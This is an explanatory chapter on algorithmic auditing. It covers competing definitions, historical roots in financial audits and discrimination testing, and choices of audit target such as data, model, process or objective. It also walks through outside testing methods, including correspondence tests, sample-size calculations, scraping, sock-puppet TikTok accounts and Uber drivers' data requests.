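# Algorithmic auditing of automated decision systems: methods, values and legitimacy

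## What an algorithmic audit is, and what it is not

In an algorithmic audit, someone assesses a particular piece of decision-making software against stated expectations, so that the organisation behind it has to answer for the software's behaviour. Researchers, journalists, consultants and regulators have audited systems that rank job applicants, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and choose what people see online. The term "audit" comes from accounting, and much of the method comes from the study of racial discrimination. Auditors still disagree about which activities count as audits.

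Hiring software illustrates what an auditor has to find out. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a company that sells applicant-screening software to large employers. According to the complaint in *Kistler et al v Eightfold AI Inc*, the software combines the application with information from online sources and scores each person from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success" in the job. The plaintiffs allege that employers typically look only at the high scorers and that applicants have no real chance to see or dispute the resulting report. Eightfold denies the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*.

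An outsider who wanted to judge such a score would need to know whether people who get a 4 do better in the job than people who get a 2, and whether the software misjudges some groups more often than others. She would also need facts from outside the software, such as where each employer sets its cut-off and whether recruiters ever override the ranking. If she found a fault, she would need to know who could make someone fix it.

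### The parts of an audit

An *automated decision system* is software that makes decisions about people, or that scores, ranks or recommends in ways that influence those decisions. The term also includes the people and rules around the software. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, quoted in Farley and Lansang (2025), uses a similarly broad definition that covers computation used to "make or aid decisions", so a score counts even if a recruiter is free to ignore it.

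The *auditee* is the organisation whose system the auditor examines, whether it built the system or merely uses it. In hiring, the auditee could usually be either the vendor or the employer. The *audit target* is what the auditor examines, which might be a model, a dataset, a whole decision process or an organisation's controls. The *audit standard* is the expectation the auditor applies to the target: a law, a technical norm, an ethical principle or a company's own claim. ("Likelihood of success" is such a claim, and an auditor could test it.) *Accountability* is a relation in which an organisation must explain its conduct to someone, often not the auditor, who can judge it and impose consequences.

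An early airline dispute shows that measuring a system's bias does not settle whether the bias is acceptable. In 1960 American Airlines developed SABRE, a reservation system for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa counts this among the earliest known audits of its kind. When the US Civil Aeronautics Board investigated in 1983, American's president, Robert Crandall, did not dispute the bias. He rejected his rivals' standard for judging it, testifying that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system" (quoted in *Auditing AI*, a 2026 book review on the site of HASTAC, a scholarly network). A regulator with power over the industry had to decide that "display bias" was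 unacceptable and ban it.

### Two definitions

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target" that evaluates it against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its stated or unstated objective. They needed a definition they could use to sort the literature, and 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 met it.

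Their definition requires an "independent" auditor only in the sense that the auditor must be operationally separate from the team that engineered the system, so both may work for the same company. The target must be concrete. An open-source component can stand in for a closed product, as when auditors tested the image-processing library OpenCV because the exam-monitoring product Proctorio relies on it, but a toy model that researchers trained for their own paper does not count. The expectations can be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. The definition excludes much academic work on fairness and safety in the abstract, which does not seek to hold anyone to account.

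The other definition comes from *Auditing AI* (2026), a short MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective, eleven specialists who include computer scientists, a historian and a journalist. The book defines an AI audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, *Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026).

That sentence does not mention independence or accountability, and the Birhane one does not mention rigour. A careful test by the engineers who built a hiring score could therefore be an audit by the MIT Press wording but not for Birhane and colleagues, while a careless test by a campaign group would be an audit only for Birhane and colleagues. The gap is probably smaller in practice, since the book treats the auditor's independence as a central issue, as Diakopoulos notes. But not all of its eleven authors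 draw the boundary in the same place. Metaxa, one of them, describes AI audits as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals, which would exclude the code reviews that other people call audits. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which took evidence on AI accountability, describes defining terms in AI policy as "ongoing and fluid".

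The Birhane definition seems more useful for anyone who cares about consequences. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, adopts it and infers that a thorough performance analysis does not finish an audit, because the audited organisation must then face consequences or act on the findings. Leaving quality out of the definition also lets people call an audit bad, which they need to do because some organisations engage in *audit washing*, using an audit to make an inadequate system or practice look acceptable.

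### Three ancestors

Part of the disagreement is inherited from financial auditing, which supplied the vocabulary, the practice of checking an organisation's claims against evidence, and the expectation that the checker should be independent. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* treats that independence as foundational to auditing in other fields. A company under financial audit has to hand over its data, but that obligation did not carry over to algorithmic auditing. Most algorithmic auditors work from the outside without the company's consent, as Penn Engineering's interview with Metaxa makes clear.

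That habit of working without consent comes from tests for discrimination in housing and jobs. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace these tests to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to measure discrimination. They had no civil rights statutes to enforce, so information was their main means of persuasion. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large in-person tests, in which testers went looking for homes and compared how sellers and landlords treated them. Later researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that differed in traits such as the applicant's apparent race. Algorithmic auditors adopted the method of comparing how similar cases are treated, and at least some of the aim of reform. In social science an audit study is always a field experiment on discrimination, but Vecchione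 and colleagues complain that "algorithmic audit" has come to mean almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

Safety certification is the third source. Before an aircraft carries passengers, certifiers review its design records and test results, then approve or reject it. Birhane and colleagues trace the practice of internal auditors to regulated industries such as aerospace, medical devices and finance. Auditing takes from certification the check before release, the records kept throughout development, and the final verdict. The conformity assessments that the EU's AI Act provides for high-risk systems look much like this. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, mention them alongside New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools, which derive far more from discrimination testing.

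The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* finds two meanings of "algorithmic audit" in use. A *bias audit* is a narrow test of one hypothesis about a system's outputs. A *regulatory inspection* is a broad check of a whole system against rules or norms, and usually needs the auditee's cooperation. Confusing the two can mislead, because a hiring tool that treats men and women alike may still have other faults that a bias audit does not test for. The same distinction also appears in EU platform regulation. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) contrasts compliance audits, which cover areas such as governance and security practices, with behavioural audits, in which bots or people act out user scenarios and record how the platform responds.

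### What an audit is not

A hiring score could go through several neighbouring procedures without anyone auditing it.

One is the benchmark evaluation, in which testers run a system on a fixed set of items and report a score. Benchmarks make products easy to compare, and an auditor may well use one. But a résumé scorer could do well on a public test set and still fall short of its vendor's claim to predict success at a particular bank. The security firm Trail of Bits made a similar point to the US government, saying that audits should assess performance against verifiable claims rather than accepted benchmarks (NTIA, *Purpose of Evaluation*). A score alone also leaves out the context a reader needs to trust it. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six kinds of missing context, including who did the testing, what access they had and who reviewed the work, and most of the evaluation reports it examined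 left out crucial parts.

An impact assessment usually happens earlier than an audit and is done by different people. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's account, the people who create or commission a system assess its possible effects on society before anyone uses it, a practice with roots in environmental impact assessment. An auditor instead checks whether a system meets an expectation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes audits from assessments by their result, because an effective external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. The distinction is less clear after launch, since researchers also carry out impact evaluations of systems already in use.

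In a transparency notice, an organisation tells people that it uses a system and roughly how. The plaintiffs suing Eightfold want something similar. As National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out, they claim that the company skipped disclosures that federal law requires, not that its algorithm was biased. If they got everything they asked for, applicants could read their reports and correct the errors, but nobody would yet know whether the scores predicted anything. Notices can also be audited. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) checked what existing registers contain against a guide to what a German public register of algorithms should contain, and recorded "No Access" where an outsider could not tell.

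An explanation of a single decision answers one applicant's question, such as why they scored a 2. The true answer may be a two-year gap in employment, but only someone who looked across many applicants would notice that the penalty for gaps fell mostly on women who had taken time out to raise children, or that gaps had no bearing on how well people did the job.

### Two borderline cases

A vendor's engineers might test their own résumé scorer for differences between men and women, fix what they find and file the results away. This is good practice, and with enough rigour it would satisfy the MIT Press wording. But it is hard to call this an audit, because the engineers are checking their own work and nobody else can judge them on it. Diakopoulos suggests calling such tests by a product team "evaluation" or "assurance".

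The answer changes if the company gives the job to a separate unit with the power to delay a launch, for instance. Keeping the results private does not decide the answer on its own. NTIA observes that companies often keep internal evaluations private and that pressure to publish them may discourage honest self-examination, but it also warns that organisations may judge themselves less strictly than an outsider would. A private audit can make engineers answer to their own board, but it does nothing for the applicant who got the 2.

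Journalists can collect a system's outputs without asking the company. The news organisation The Markup did this by recruiting volunteers to install a custom browser that tracked data about their Facebook and YouTube accounts. On the strict view, this is not an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires formal access and accepts that oversight without adequate access is "not conventionally considered audits per se". This requirement makes sense in accounting, because nobody should sign off books they have never seen.

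Discrimination testers never had permission, though, and could hardly have asked for it, because a landlord who knew about the test would have behaved better than usual. Birhane and colleagues include journalism among the fields where people audit. According to Guillaud's *Auditer l'IA* (2026), the MIT Press book treats as an audit the 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Counting such work as an audit seems better than excluding it, provided the journalist judges the outputs against some expectation and does not just publish them. An audit done without permission is still an audit, although the auditor can see less and is exposed to corporate retaliation and attacks on her method. Informal audits can also lead to formal ones. ProPublica also reported in 2016 that Facebook allowed discriminatory ad targeting,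 and Guillaud recounts that the resulting legal settlement, in 2022, required the company to undergo regular independent audits.

### Who audits, and with what access

In an *internal audit*, the auditee's own staff do the work. In a *commissioned audit*, the auditee hires a firm, which creates a conflict of interest. In an *outside audit*, the auditor has no contract with the auditee. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls these first-, second- and third-party audits. Birhane and colleagues use "internal" more broadly, for any auditor with a contract with the auditee, including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to have.

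An audit can be completed without its results being made public. Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, counts fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits of deployed systems across the Global South in a decade. She also describes two national audits that were completed but never released, one of a child-welfare risk model and one of a job-matching algorithm.

Auditors also differ in the access they have. With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor can inspect the code, parameters and internal workings of the model. With *outside-the-box access*, the auditor can see surrounding material, such as training data, design documents and logs, and can talk to staff. Companies resist deeper access on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy. How much access an auditor needs appears to depend on the task.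 In experiments on small classifiers, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that extra queries and computing power improved estimates of a fairness gap more than deeper access did, but that access was decisive for catching a developer who had tampered with the model's reported answers.

People outside a hiring process often lack even black-box access, which means being able to submit inputs to a system and see its outputs. An applicant can submit an application to Eightfold's software, but according to the plaintiffs, the score goes to the employer and the applicant learns only whether they got an interview or a rejection.

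## What an audit examines: the model, the wider system or the organisation

An auditor with full access to a hiring tool still has to choose what to examine and which standard to apply, and those choices largely determine what she can find. If she compares the scores the software gives men and women, she may find a gap, but she won't learn whether recruiters ignore the scores or whether high scorers turn out to be good at the job. Similarly, if she has agreed to check only whether the tool meets its vendor's specification for accuracy, she could honestly pass one that breaks discrimination law.

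An auditor can choose from roughly five targets: the training data, the model, the whole decision process, the organisation's controls, and the objective set for the system.

### The training data and the model

An auditor can examine the training data, the past cases from which a model learns, to find out which people are missing. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs, perform poorly on Black patients, probably because developers trained the underlying algorithm mostly on White patients (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, 2021). A data audit could have raised that suspicion early, but measuring how wrong the readings were would have required tests on patients. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that even in a balanced sample, a proxy (a measurable stand-in for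 the thing one cares about) can misrepresent the real thing.

An auditor who tests only the model can learn whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others, but not what people do with its output. *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), mentions supermarket cameras that assess whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. Tests could show that the model misjudges the ages of some ethnic groups, but the auditor would have to look beyond the model to learn whether a cashier then checks the customer's ID or refuses the sale. The DRCF calls the whole arrangement, including any human review, the "decision architecture", and says regulators care about all of it.

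Most measurement covers only the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of the measures used to evaluate AI responsibly targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

### The whole decision process

An auditor who follows cases from start to finish can see where people from a particular group drop out. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) did this for Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record paired one candidate with one vacancy.

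The agency's process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords, then runs a search on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The platform returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist. The employer then interviews the shortlisted candidates and decides whom to hire.

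Overall, the process looked fair to women, who made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of the people employers hired. The difference was not statistically significant. But the picture changed when Galdón-Clavell broke the shortlisting figures down by type of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-salary (€15,000–24,000) | 7.43% | 9.45% |
| High-salary (over €24,000) | 6.74% | 8.12% |
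| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% |

Jobs paying under €15,000 showed no significant gap.

Some of the disparity was already present in the search results. In 15 of 20 sectors, the process matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than men's, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. More disparity appeared when analysts drew up shortlists. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of shortlisted ones. In healthcare, however, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points. People aged 55 and over, who are 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, did not appear in the data at any stage. They may never have registered, the searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

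It is easier to find where a gap opens in a recruitment process than to find its cause. The agency kept no record of the keywords that analysts chose, or of whether they used the platform's filters for sex and age. TalentClue's matching logic was secret, and the dataset had nothing on candidates' skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. The audit's funding covered only bias and fairness, so it didn't assess whether the process found suitable people for the jobs.

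The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also varied by year, shrinking from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell by half. An auditor who looked only at 2022 would have reported a much milder problem.

Galdón-Clavell's conclusion that an audit of the model's outputs would have passed this system seems only partly right. The reassuring figure compares registered candidates with hired ones, so it already covers the whole process, including human decisions. Splitting the numbers by salary and contract exposed most of the gaps, and someone auditing a single model could do that too. Auditing more than the model was useful because it showed that women's share fell between the search results and the shortlist, and that the agency had no way to check the platform it depended on.

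Faults can also lie in the connections between parts. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed and 346 people died. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to a change in the control software that nobody had reviewed adequately, and partly to pilots who had no training in countering the errors that followed. Aviation has had dedicated audits of such connections since the 1960s. In AI, Davis and colleagues distinguish three places where an auditor might look:

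- Between components of one system, as when patient records reach a diagnostic model in the wrong format.
- Between a system and its surroundings, as when doctors work its recommendations into triage.
- Between two AI systems, as when a language model summarises a patient's record and a second model uses the summary to predict risk.

Both models in the last example could pass separate audits without anyone discovering that the summaries leave out facts the second model needs.

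Davis and colleagues searched the literature in November 2024 and screened 4,259 documents, of which 58 treated integration as central to an audit. That ratio exaggerates how rare such audits are, because 1,443 of the documents were duplicates and the search terms were deliberately broad. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed a new method rather than applying an existing one. Technical performance was a concern in 69.0% of them, but only 10.3% assessed whether the connected parts were compatible, and only 6.9% assessed whether anyone had clear authority over the decisions.

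### The organisation's controls

An auditor can also examine the company instead of its software. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, separates *technology-oriented* audits, which assess what a system does, from *process-oriented* audits, which assess how its provider governs it. A process-oriented audit might examine how a company trains its staff, assembles its data, tests a model before release and monitors it afterwards. In 2021, for instance, the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to check its use of AI in drug development against its own published ethics principles.

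This kind of audit can show whether a company would notice if its hiring score went wrong, but not whether the score is wrong today. Drawing on the history of safety auditing, Mökander warns that such work can turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security. A technology audit can show whether the score is wrong, and researchers can often do one without the company's cooperation, but the outputs alone seldom explain where a fault came from.

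The DRCF illustrates how the approaches fit together with the example of a platform that uses an algorithm to moderate hate speech. One auditor could read the company's definition of hate speech, compare it with the legal one, and check which posts go to a human moderator. Another could create fake accounts, post harmful, harmless and ambiguous material, and record what the system does. A third could inspect the training data and the criteria developers used to optimise the model.

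Mökander thinks auditors should combine technology and process audits, and the Barcelona case supports him. The missing keyword records are a failure of the agency's controls and one reason nobody could explain the gaps in the shortlists.

### The objective

Auditing any of the targets described so far doesn't establish whether the system has the right objective. Mökander, borrowing from Russell and colleagues, distinguishes "did we build the system right?" from "did we build the right system?" Sometimes the objective differs from what users would expect. When Australia's competition regulator inspected the hotel site Trivago, it found that the rankings favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates.

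In a harder case, from American health care, nobody seems to have intended any harm. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that health systems use to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They obtained risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually, they also had the software's inputs, the quantity it predicted, and records of the patients' later health and costs. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

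At the 97th percentile of the software's risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and health systems treated that prediction as a measure of medical need. But care for Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because Black patients faced barriers to getting care and, once they got it, were treated worse or trusted it less. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill they were.

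Many reasonable audits would have passed this software:

- **An audit of the inputs** would have found that race was absent.
- **An accuracy test** would have found that it predicted cost well. The Society of Actuaries used cost as its yardstick when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one.
- **A comparison of predictions by race** would have found that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.
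- **A comparison of selection rates** would have found the software apparently favouring Black patients, who were 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the people it flagged automatically.
- **A check for human oversight** would have found doctors reviewing the scores. In practice they corrected little. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

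To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the flagged group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu present that rise as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation used information about how ill patients actually were, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions. Obermeyer's team also trained new models on the hospital's data. The Black share of the highest-risk group was nearly twice as high with a model that predicted chronic conditions (26.7%) as with one that predicted cost (14.1%). Those figures are probably a better guide to what a developer could have achieved.

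The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* turns this experience into a procedure. An auditor first writes down what the system should predict, the "ideal target", and then finds out what it actually predicts, the "actual target". In the playbook's worked example, the team that uses the software calls it a "risk engine", and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's spending. No automated check will catch the mismatch, because a person has to define the ideal target.

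Examining the objective doesn't tell an auditor how well the model meets it. Data alone can't settle which objective is right or who should choose it. Choosing cost made some sense, since the programme existed partly to save money. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest that auditors should at least record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, and why the proxy represents the underlying goal.

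### Does it work at all?

The hospital software failed on fairness and on *validity*, the requirement that a score measure what its users take it to measure. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that "deployed AI systems often do not work", and they think scholars, the press and policymakers pay too little attention to this problem. In their view, debates about ethics often skip the prior question of whether a system does anything useful.

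Software that scored job applicants at random would select men and women at about the same rate, so it would pass a bias audit despite being useless. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, describes a similar worry in the literature, that auditors who look only at demographic parity will end up "rubber-stamping" flawed tools.

Validity is hard to test in hiring, though, and *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) notes that few people have tried. The direct test compares scores with later job performance, which an employer can observe only for the people it hired. Evaluators often use human ratings or past hiring decisions instead, which may reflect past biases. If Eightfold's scores agreed with recruiters' judgements, that would show that the software imitates recruiters, not that it predicts "likelihood of success". *Falsifying Discriminant Validity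 of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) offers a more limited test, which checks whether a model is predicting something it was not meant to predict. The paper warns that a model that passes could still be unfair or unsuitable.

The main problem with asking "does it work?" first is that the question means little until someone says what the system is for. The hospital software worked by the industry's own standard. Even a valid score can be a bad basis for a decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* observes that a real statistical association may reflect structural disadvantage, and using it to allocate opportunities could be unacceptable however accurate it is.

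Raji and colleagues seem right that an employer deciding whether to adopt a system should first ask whether it works. If it doesn't, it has no benefits to set against its errors, and the employer has no good reason to use it, fair or not. The order of an auditor's tests is a separate matter, because evidence about job performance may take years to collect, while a gap in selection rates can show up within weeks. If an auditor finds that a tool rejects far more women than equally qualified men, she shouldn't wait for the performance data to report it.

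## Testing a system from the outside

An auditor can often measure a gap like that without the company's help by sending the system inputs she chooses and comparing the results for different groups. Auditors disagree about whether this *black-box testing* tells them enough to judge a system, but outsiders seldom have an alternative.

### The steps of a test

Suppose the auditor suspects that a résumé-screening tool treats women worse than men. She would work roughly like this:

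1. She turns the suspicion into a question that data could answer, such as whether the tool advances applications with women's names less often than the same applications with men's names. She also decides how large a gap would matter, before she has seen any results.
2. She prepares matched inputs, in this case pairs of applications with the same jobs, degrees and skills.
3. She chooses a sample of vacancies. If she includes only clerical jobs, she will learn little about engineering ones.
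4. She submits the applications and records every response. Chance decides which name goes on which application, so that nothing else differs systematically between the groups.
5. She compares the rates at which the two groups advance.
6. She works out how easily luck could have produced the gap, and how far the result applies beyond her sample.

Outside audits differ mainly in where the inputs come from and how the auditor collects the responses. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of public systems and sorted them into five categories by method. Only one category, the code audit, requires access to the system's internals. Bandy puts querying a company's programming interface and scraping web pages in one category, but the two give an auditor very different amounts of control.

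### Matched applications

In a *correspondence test*, researchers send employers fictitious job applications. The method goes back to at least 1970 in Britain. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés.

The researchers wanted résumés that looked real without belonging to anyone. They started with ones that job seekers had posted online and removed the names and contact details. They used the Boston résumés in Chicago and the Chicago résumés in Boston, replacing the schools and employers with local ones. To choose first names, they searched Massachusetts birth records for names that were much more common among Black babies than White babies, or the reverse. Then they asked people in public places in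 Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't see them as distinctively Black names, even though the birth records showed that they were.

Each advertisement typically got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, one résumé, chosen at random, carried a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Applicants with White-sounding names got about one callback for every 10 résumés, and applicants with Black-sounding names about one for every 15. A White-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. Because the names were assigned at random, other differences between the résumés do not plausibly explain the gap.

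Earlier researchers had less control because they sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews. Even actors matched for height, dress and manner differ in other ways, and those who know a study's purpose may behave accordingly. Paper applicants avoid both problems but can't attend interviews, so Bertrand and Mullainathan learned nothing about job offers or pay. They also measured reactions to names rather than to race itself, and an employer might take "Lakisha" as a sign of social class. To check this, they used birth records to compare names by the mothers' education, and found it had little relationship with callbacks.

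An auditor can run the same test on an employer that uses screening software, but the callbacks would reflect both the software and the recruiters, so she could not tell which caused a gap.

### How many applications are enough?

Suppose an auditor sends employers 1,000 matched applications for each of two groups. Employers call back 120 applicants from the first group (12%) and 90 from the second (9%). Chance would usually produce some gap even if employers treated both groups alike, so the auditor needs to know how large a gap chance alone tends to produce.

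If there were no real difference, the best estimate of the shared callback rate would be 210 out of 2,000, or 10.5%. The *standard error*, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one test to the next, is then

√(0.105 × 0.895 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0137

or about 1.4 percentage points. Dividing the observed gap by the standard error gives z = 0.03 / 0.0137 ≈ 2.2. Luck alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time, so by the usual convention this gap is statistically significant.

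With 200 applications per group, the same callback rates would mean 24 callbacks against 18. The standard error rises to about 3.1 points and z falls to about 1.0, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

| Applications per group | z | 95% confidence interval for the gap | Chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | −3.0 to +9.0 points | 16% |
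| 1,000 | 2.2 | +0.3 to +5.7 points | 59% |

A company would be wrong to present the smaller test as proof of equal treatment, because the result is compatible both with equal treatment and with a gap three times as large as the one the auditor measured. If the true gap is 3 percentage points, a test this size will miss it about five times in six. The auditor would need roughly 1,640 applications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found a gap of about 3 points, and they sent nearly 5,000 résumés.

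Before she can pass a system, an auditor needs to set the largest gap she would tolerate, say 2 points. She then has to collect enough applications for the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit, because failing to find a gap is not enough. Neither of these tests comes close to meeting that requirement.

The calculation assumes that applications are independent. If both members of a pair go to the same employer, they aren't, and she should instead count the employers that called back only one of the two, which usually makes the test more sensitive. If she compares 20 pairs of groups at the 5% threshold, she should expect about one false alarm even if the system treats everyone alike.

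### Direct queries and scraping

If a company sells access to its model through a programming interface (API), an auditor can send inputs straight to the model. *Gender Shades* tested commercial facial-analysis services this way, comparing how well each one classified faces of different skin colours and genders. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), the results varied significantly between groups. When researchers repeated the study a year later, every company in the original audit had released a new version with smaller disparities.

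Direct queries let an auditor choose each input, repeat it, and often run thousands of cases cheaply. But she is testing the model apart from the product people use. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that an API may not return the same results as the company's own website, so she has to compare the two. When the inputs are photographs, hers may also be sharper or better lit than the ones customers upload.

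Many systems offer no such interface. An auditor can then use *scraping*, which means writing a program to collect what a website shows its visitors. Researchers scraped TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two sites where customers hire people for odd jobs and freelance work. They collected workers' profiles, reviews, ratings and positions in search results, then used regression to test whether gender and race were associated with a worker's rating and search position.

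An auditor who scrapes a site collects real data but doesn't control the conditions that produced it, so she can report patterns but not causes. In one scraping study, the researchers had to label workers' gender and race by hand and couldn't obtain their locations. The missing locations were a serious gap because customers may reasonably prefer workers who live nearby, and in a segregated city distance is correlated with race. Scraping also tends to miss content that a site personalizes, and a small redesign of the site can break the scraper.

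The most common method is to collect data without imitating any particular kind of user. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of public platforms, and 87 of them used this method.

### Invented accounts

Some systems respond to what each person has done before, so an auditor has to supply a history. The auditor can do this with a *sock puppet*, an account run by a program that imitates a user.

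For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) opened 21 new TikTok accounts every week from the end of April to early November 2024. They made each account appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, most accounts played up to 400 videos that favoured one party. For the next six days, the accounts played whatever TikTok recommended, ten videos at a time with an hour's pause between batches. Three accounts a week skipped the first stage, to represent people with no particular interest in politics. Three language models then labelled the politics of each video from its transcript, and the researchers used the majority label.

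Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 11.5% and 8.0%, and a different number of runs. Differences in likes, views and follower counts did not explain the gap.

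The design let Ibrahim and colleagues fix each user's location and viewing history, but the comparison is looser than in a résumé test. Bertrand and Mullainathan could put either kind of name on the same résumé, whereas the Republican and Democratic accounts had to watch different videos, which may have differed in tone or popularity as well as in politics. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes one way to reduce this problem. The researchers trained 25 accounts on left- and right-leaning channels paired by popularity. They also looked at about 60 recommended videos per account to check that the recommendations matched the intended leaning.

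Sock puppets don't closely imitate real users. Few people watch as many as 400 political videos from one side in a day. Platforms also shut down accounts that look automated, and running sock puppets may breach the terms of service. Ibrahim and colleagues kept 323 of their 567 runs. TikTok's bot detection, internet outages and their own rules for matching accounts eliminated the rest. They had planned to continue until after the inauguration in January 2025, but stricter bot detection stopped them on 11 November 2024. Only 22.8% of the recommended videos had English transcripts, although a sample of the others showed a similar partisan mix.

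### Records from real users

Real users can provide data that invented users can't. Some auditors ask volunteers to record what they see, as The Markup did with its custom browser. In Britain and the EU, people can also use data protection law to demand their personal data from a company and then give it to researchers.

For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues obtained the records of 258 British Uber drivers this way, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and the drivers helped choose what to measure.

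Early in 2023, Uber began setting the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking. Uber said its cut had remained stable. In the drivers' records, the mean cut stayed at 25%, but the median rose from 25% to 29%. Uber took more than half of the fare on some trips, and its share tended to be larger when the fare was high. Of 114 drivers with records from both the year before the change and the year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

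Test queries could hardly have revealed this to an outsider, because the evidence was a record of actual fares and pay. But Binns and colleagues had to take the data as Uber supplied it. Each driver's records came in 40 to 45 files, with no number linking payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time. From February 2022 until the new pricing began, the field for the passenger's fare seems to have contained something other than the fare. The researchers therefore have no figures for Uber's cut in the year just before the change, when such figures would have been most useful.

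The drivers also volunteered, from a workforce of about 100,000, and people with a grievance may be more likely to sign up. Passenger demand and the number of drivers may have changed over the same period, so Binns and colleagues do not attribute the fall in hourly pay to the new pricing alone.

Auditors also compare their test results with records of real use, because an auditee may respond differently to queries it recognises as tests.

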